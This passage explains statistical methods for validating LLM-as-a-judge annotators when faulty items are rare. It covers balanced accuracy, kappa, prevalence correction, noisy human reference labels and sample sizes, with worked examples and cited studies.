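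Balanced accuracy weights a miss more heavily than a false flag, by a factor equal to the number of common items divided by the number of rare ones. That factor is about 8 in this sample and 49 at a prevalence of 2%, but a miss doesn't become six times as serious just because faulty summaries are rarer. For a team that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false flag, the discriminating annotator is much the better choice at a prevalence of 11%. At 1%, it would wrongly flag about 145 of every 1,000 summaries to catch eight faulty ones, and the team would do better to flag nothing. Balanced accuracy favours the discriminating annotator in both cases.

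*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimating how common a problem is from content filtering, where the LLM decides which outputs to suppress. The paper measures the error of such an estimate as the share the LLM flags minus the share people flag. The constant annotator flags 0% of our summaries and the discriminating one flags 22%, so they tie on this measure, each 11 points from the true 11%. But the Rogan–Gladen correction can recover the true share only from the discriminating annotator's labels.

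Lee and colleagues show that, without a correction, an LLM judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. For the discriminating annotator, the change from overestimating to underestimating comes at a true share of about 45%. The relative error can be large when the true share is very small. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share were 0.1%, an LLM that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content would produce an estimate of 0.19%, almost double the true share.

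Balanced accuracy would be a poor guide here. That LLM's balanced accuracy is 0.95. Another LLM that caught every violation but wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable content would score higher, at 0.975, even though its estimate of the violating share would be 5.1%. Dobi and colleagues instead choose prompts that minimise false flags while keeping sensitivity above a set level. They normally report the uncorrected share, and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share.

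Accuracy can also mislead researchers who want to use an LLM judge to estimate how often another model is right. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight LLMs judged each other's answers to multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, producing 413,562 judgments. Claude Sonnet 5 had an accuracy of 0.84 when it judged GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have had an accuracy of 0.81.

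The study divides the number of human labels a team would need to estimate a model's accuracy directly by the number it would need to measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, this ratio was 0.25, so using the judge would take four times as many human labels. GPT-5.5's accuracy as a judge of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B was only slightly higher, at 0.89, but the ratio was 1.45. Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. By the same formula, the discriminating annotator's ratio is about 0.35. These ratios assume the team uses the judge's measured error rates for only one model, so reusing those error rates for several models could make a judge worthwhile.

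Researchers could measure how often the choice of label mix changes which LLM looks best, though no experiment can determine how heavily a team should weigh a miss. They could take a large set with reliable labels, draw subsamples with prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%, and rank the same LLMs on each. SummEval is large enough for a first attempt because it has about 176 summaries whose majority vote on Consistency is below 5.

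If the two judges in the first example by Collot and colleagues kept the same error rates as prevalence changed, Judge B would be more accurate below a prevalence of about 27%, and Judge A would be more accurate above it. Judge B would have the higher kappa below about 14%, and Judge A above it. Judge A would have the higher balanced accuracy at every prevalence. A harder test would use separate datasets whose prevalences differ naturally, because rare items may be harder to recognise in one dataset than in another.

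### Are the human labels the truth or another opinion?

Suppose that of 1,000 summaries, 20 clearly contain an error, 50 are debatable and 930 are clearly faithful. A human and an LLM agree on all the clear cases, but only one of them flags the debatable summaries:

| Who flags the debatable summaries | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
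| LLM only | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Human only | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Kappa is the same in both rows because it treats the two annotators alike. Balanced accuracy treats the human's labels as true, so in the second row it counts the LLM as missing 50 of 70 faulty summaries. The low score is fair if those 50 really are faulty, but if the human is just stricter, the LLM loses a third of a point over a difference of opinion. Reweighting by the human label has the same effect.

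Even when every item has a true label, a human's uses of a rare label are often wrong. Suppose the rare label is correct for 20 of 1,000 items, and a careful annotator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The annotator correctly gives the rare label to 18 of the 20 items, but also wrongly gives it to about 20 of the other 980, so only 48% of the annotator's rare labels are right.

Reweighting gives these doubtful labels a great deal of influence. Because the annotator calls 3.8% of the items rare, each of those items gets a weight of about 27, while the others get a weight of about 1. A majority vote of three such annotators is far more reliable if they make their mistakes independently. The table shows how a perfect LLM would score against each:

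| Human reference | Rare labels that are right | Weight of each rare-labelled item | Perfect LLM's sensitivity | Perfect LLM's balanced accuracy | Perfect LLM's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 48% | 27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Majority of three | 94% | 49 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Kappa treats the LLM and the single annotator alike, but the annotator's errors still lower it. At this prevalence, the annotator's specificity would have to be about 99.8% for 90% of their rare-class labels to be correct.

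Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem with an LLM's labels as the reference. The LLM labelled radiology reports, and the researchers used its labels to test a diagnostic model. At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect model appeared to catch only 53% of cases when the LLM had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the apparent sensitivity would then be 69%.)

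Such errors do less harm to rankings. If the LLMs' mistakes are unrelated to the human's, each LLM's measured J is its true J multiplied by the same factor:

factor = share of the human's rare labels that are right + share of the human's common labels that are right − 1

With one annotator, the gaps between the LLMs' measured balanced accuracies shrink to 0.48 of their true size. The LLMs stay in the correct order on average, but detecting the smaller gaps takes more items. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, random human errors likewise had only a modest effect on which judge ranked best. But an LLM that made exactly the same mistakes as the human would have a measured balanced accuracy of 1, higher than the 0.74 of a perfect LLM.

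Shared mistakes also weaken majority votes. If half of each annotator's false flags fall on items that mislead everyone, only about 66% of the majority's rare labels are right, compared with 94% when all mistakes are independent.

A panel of three gives the weighted alt-test even less protection. The test by Calderon and colleagues leaves out one person, so only two remain. If it breaks their ties at random, their vote is no more accurate than one person's label, and again only 48% of the rare labels are right. Starting with four annotators would leave three and raise this to 94%. Panels often have fewer than four people. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of three human evaluators among the 36 studies that used any.

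More annotators help only if they recognise the rare class well enough. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, study annotators who recognise one class well but the other badly. They prove that, with enough independent annotators, the majority vote is almost always right if, in essence, the annotators' average accuracy on each class is above one half. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If each annotator catches only 40% of the rare items, a majority of three catches just 35%, and adding more annotators lowers that share further.

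Singer and colleagues tested majority voting on real datasets with known labels. Across 16 datasets with two classes, it recovered 73% of the rarer class on average. It did much worse on a weather-sentiment dataset with several classes, where the most common class was about ten times as frequent as the rarest. Each item had 20 labels, but the vote recovered only 11% of the rarest class, which the published figures imply was one item out of nine. Imbalance alone doesn't explain such failures, since majority voting recovered 83% of the rare class in a set of Amazon reviews with a ratio of nearly 9 to 1.

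Their alternative, CC-Rasch, estimates how good each annotator is at recognising each class and how hard each item is, without true labels. It raised the average recovery on the two-class datasets to 86%. On the Amazon reviews, it recovered 94% of the rare class, but macro-F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.76, which means it also gave the rare label to many more items from the common class. Finding more rare items this way could make a reference set worse for reweighting, because every wrong rare label gets a large weight.

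Adding annotators also can't establish a single true label for an item with several defensible ones. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) describes how people usually have to choose one rating even if they consider two reasonable. An LLM may share their view of an item but choose the other rating. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, judges chosen by their agreement with these forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a method that allowed several ratings.

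The earlier version includes a case in which forced choices can't show which judge is best. People had rated online comments for toxicity, and "not toxic" and "hard to say" were combined into one answer. The researchers tried different assumptions about how many of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If at most 20% would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five older LLMs at matching human decisions about which comments to suppress. At 30%, Mistral Small matched 84% of the decisions and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 55%. If people marked every answer they considered reasonable, researchers wouldn't have to guess this share.

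How to treat a lone dissenter also depends on whether the human labels have a true answer or are just opinions. For subjective tasks such as labelling hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items that a single annotator flags. If there is a true answer, this could badly distort the results. With three of the annotators described above and a prevalence of 2%, nearly 6% of items would get exactly one flag, and only about 1% of those would truly belong to the rare class. But if the flags reflect how different groups experience the same remark, ignoring them would discard what the study is meant to measure. In such cases, Omar and colleagues propose running their test separately for each group, because an LLM can pass overall without matching a smaller group's views.

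Expert relabelling could show which situation a team is in. Without seeing the earlier labels, the experts should recheck every item that either the human or the LLM gave the rare label, mixed with some that both gave the common label. This takes little work when few items have the rare label. In the example with 1,000 items, the annotator gave it to only about 38. If the experts agree with each other and reject about half of the annotator's rare labels, most of the problem was human error. If the experts disagree with each other, the team has little reason to treat either label as true, and should report kappa or let people give several answers.

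If experts recheck only the items the human gave the rare label, they won't see the ones the human missed, which may be the hardest to recognise. They therefore also need to check the items the LLM flagged. Pinterest's experts typically find that content the LLM wrongly flags is close to breaking the rules. Dobi and colleagues still count these flags as errors, because they aim to measure violations of the written policy.

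### How many rare items are enough?

The left-out human in the weighted alt-test example matched the others on 8 of the 11 lower-rated summaries, or 73%. By Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 90%. (The more cautious exact method gives 39% to 94%.) Halving the width of Wilson's interval would take about 53 rare items. The number of items that people would have to label at random to find them depends on the prevalence:

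| Prevalence of the rare label | Items to find 11 rare ones, on average | Items to find 53 rare ones, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 106 |
| 11% | 100 | 482 |
| 8.3% | 133 | 639 |
| 2% | 550 | 2,650 |
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 53,000 |

The guidance for both versions of the alt-test is that about 100 items are often enough. If 2% of items have the rare label, a random sample of 100 would contain two of them on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none.

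Comparing two annotators takes even more items. Suppose one truly catches 9 in 11 rare items and the other 8 in 11. If they make their mistakes independently, a study would need about 330 rare items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. That means labelling about 3,000 items at a prevalence of 11%, or 16,500 at 2%. The study would need fewer if the annotators tended to miss the same items, because only the items on which they differ affect the comparison.

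In simulations by Collot and colleagues, adding labels beyond about 1,000 to 2,000 hardly improved the choice of judge. They concluded that the choice of measure then matters more than a few extra labels. But most of their simulated judges were easy to tell apart, which may make the problem look easier than it is. Telling apart real judges with similar sensitivities would require many more rare items.

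Accuracy has a narrower confidence interval because it uses every item. The discriminating annotator's accuracy of 0.85 has an interval of about 0.77 to 0.91, even though only 11 of the 100 summaries are faulty. But the interval is narrow mostly because of the 89 faithful summaries, so it provides little evidence of how well the annotator recognises faulty ones. James recommends reporting confidence intervals and prevalence with any agreement score.

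The best mix of items to label also depends on the job. For a fixed number of human labels, the most precise estimate of the discriminating annotator's balanced accuracy would come from an almost even split, with 52% faulty summaries and 48% faithful ones. To estimate the share of faulty summaries in a corpus with the Rogan–Gladen correction, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives a different split:

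rare items : common items = x√(TPR(1 − TPR)) : (1 − x)√(FPR(1 − FPR))

Here x is the true prevalence in the corpus. For the discriminating annotator and a prevalence of 11%, the best split is 12% faulty and 88% faithful, almost the same as in a random sample. Collecting extra faulty items would therefore help a team measure the annotator's balanced accuracy, but would hardly help it correct an estimate for this corpus.

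At very low prevalence, a sample can even contain too few common items. To show with 95% confidence that an LLM wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of acceptable content, people would have to check about 3,000 acceptable items and find no false flags. At Pinterest's hypothetical prevalence of 0.1%, half of the LLM's flags could still be wrong.

Dobi and colleagues recommend that teams using a model's risk scores to find more rare items try sampling with and without the scores for a few days and count the violations each method finds. Relying more heavily on the scores finds more violations but lowers the effective sample size, so they recommend relying on the scores only as much as needed to find enough violations. In their simulations, precision fell sharply when the sampling favoured high-risk items too strongly.

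Researchers can test directly how many rare items a particular comparison needs. From a large, carefully labelled set, they could draw many samples with 10, 50 and 300 rare items, choose the best LLM in each by the same measure, and count how often the choice matches the one from the full set. If samples with 10 rare items nearly always gave the same winner, collecting more would waste money for that comparison. If the winner kept changing even with 50, a published ranking based on 11 would be very weak evidence of which LLM is best.
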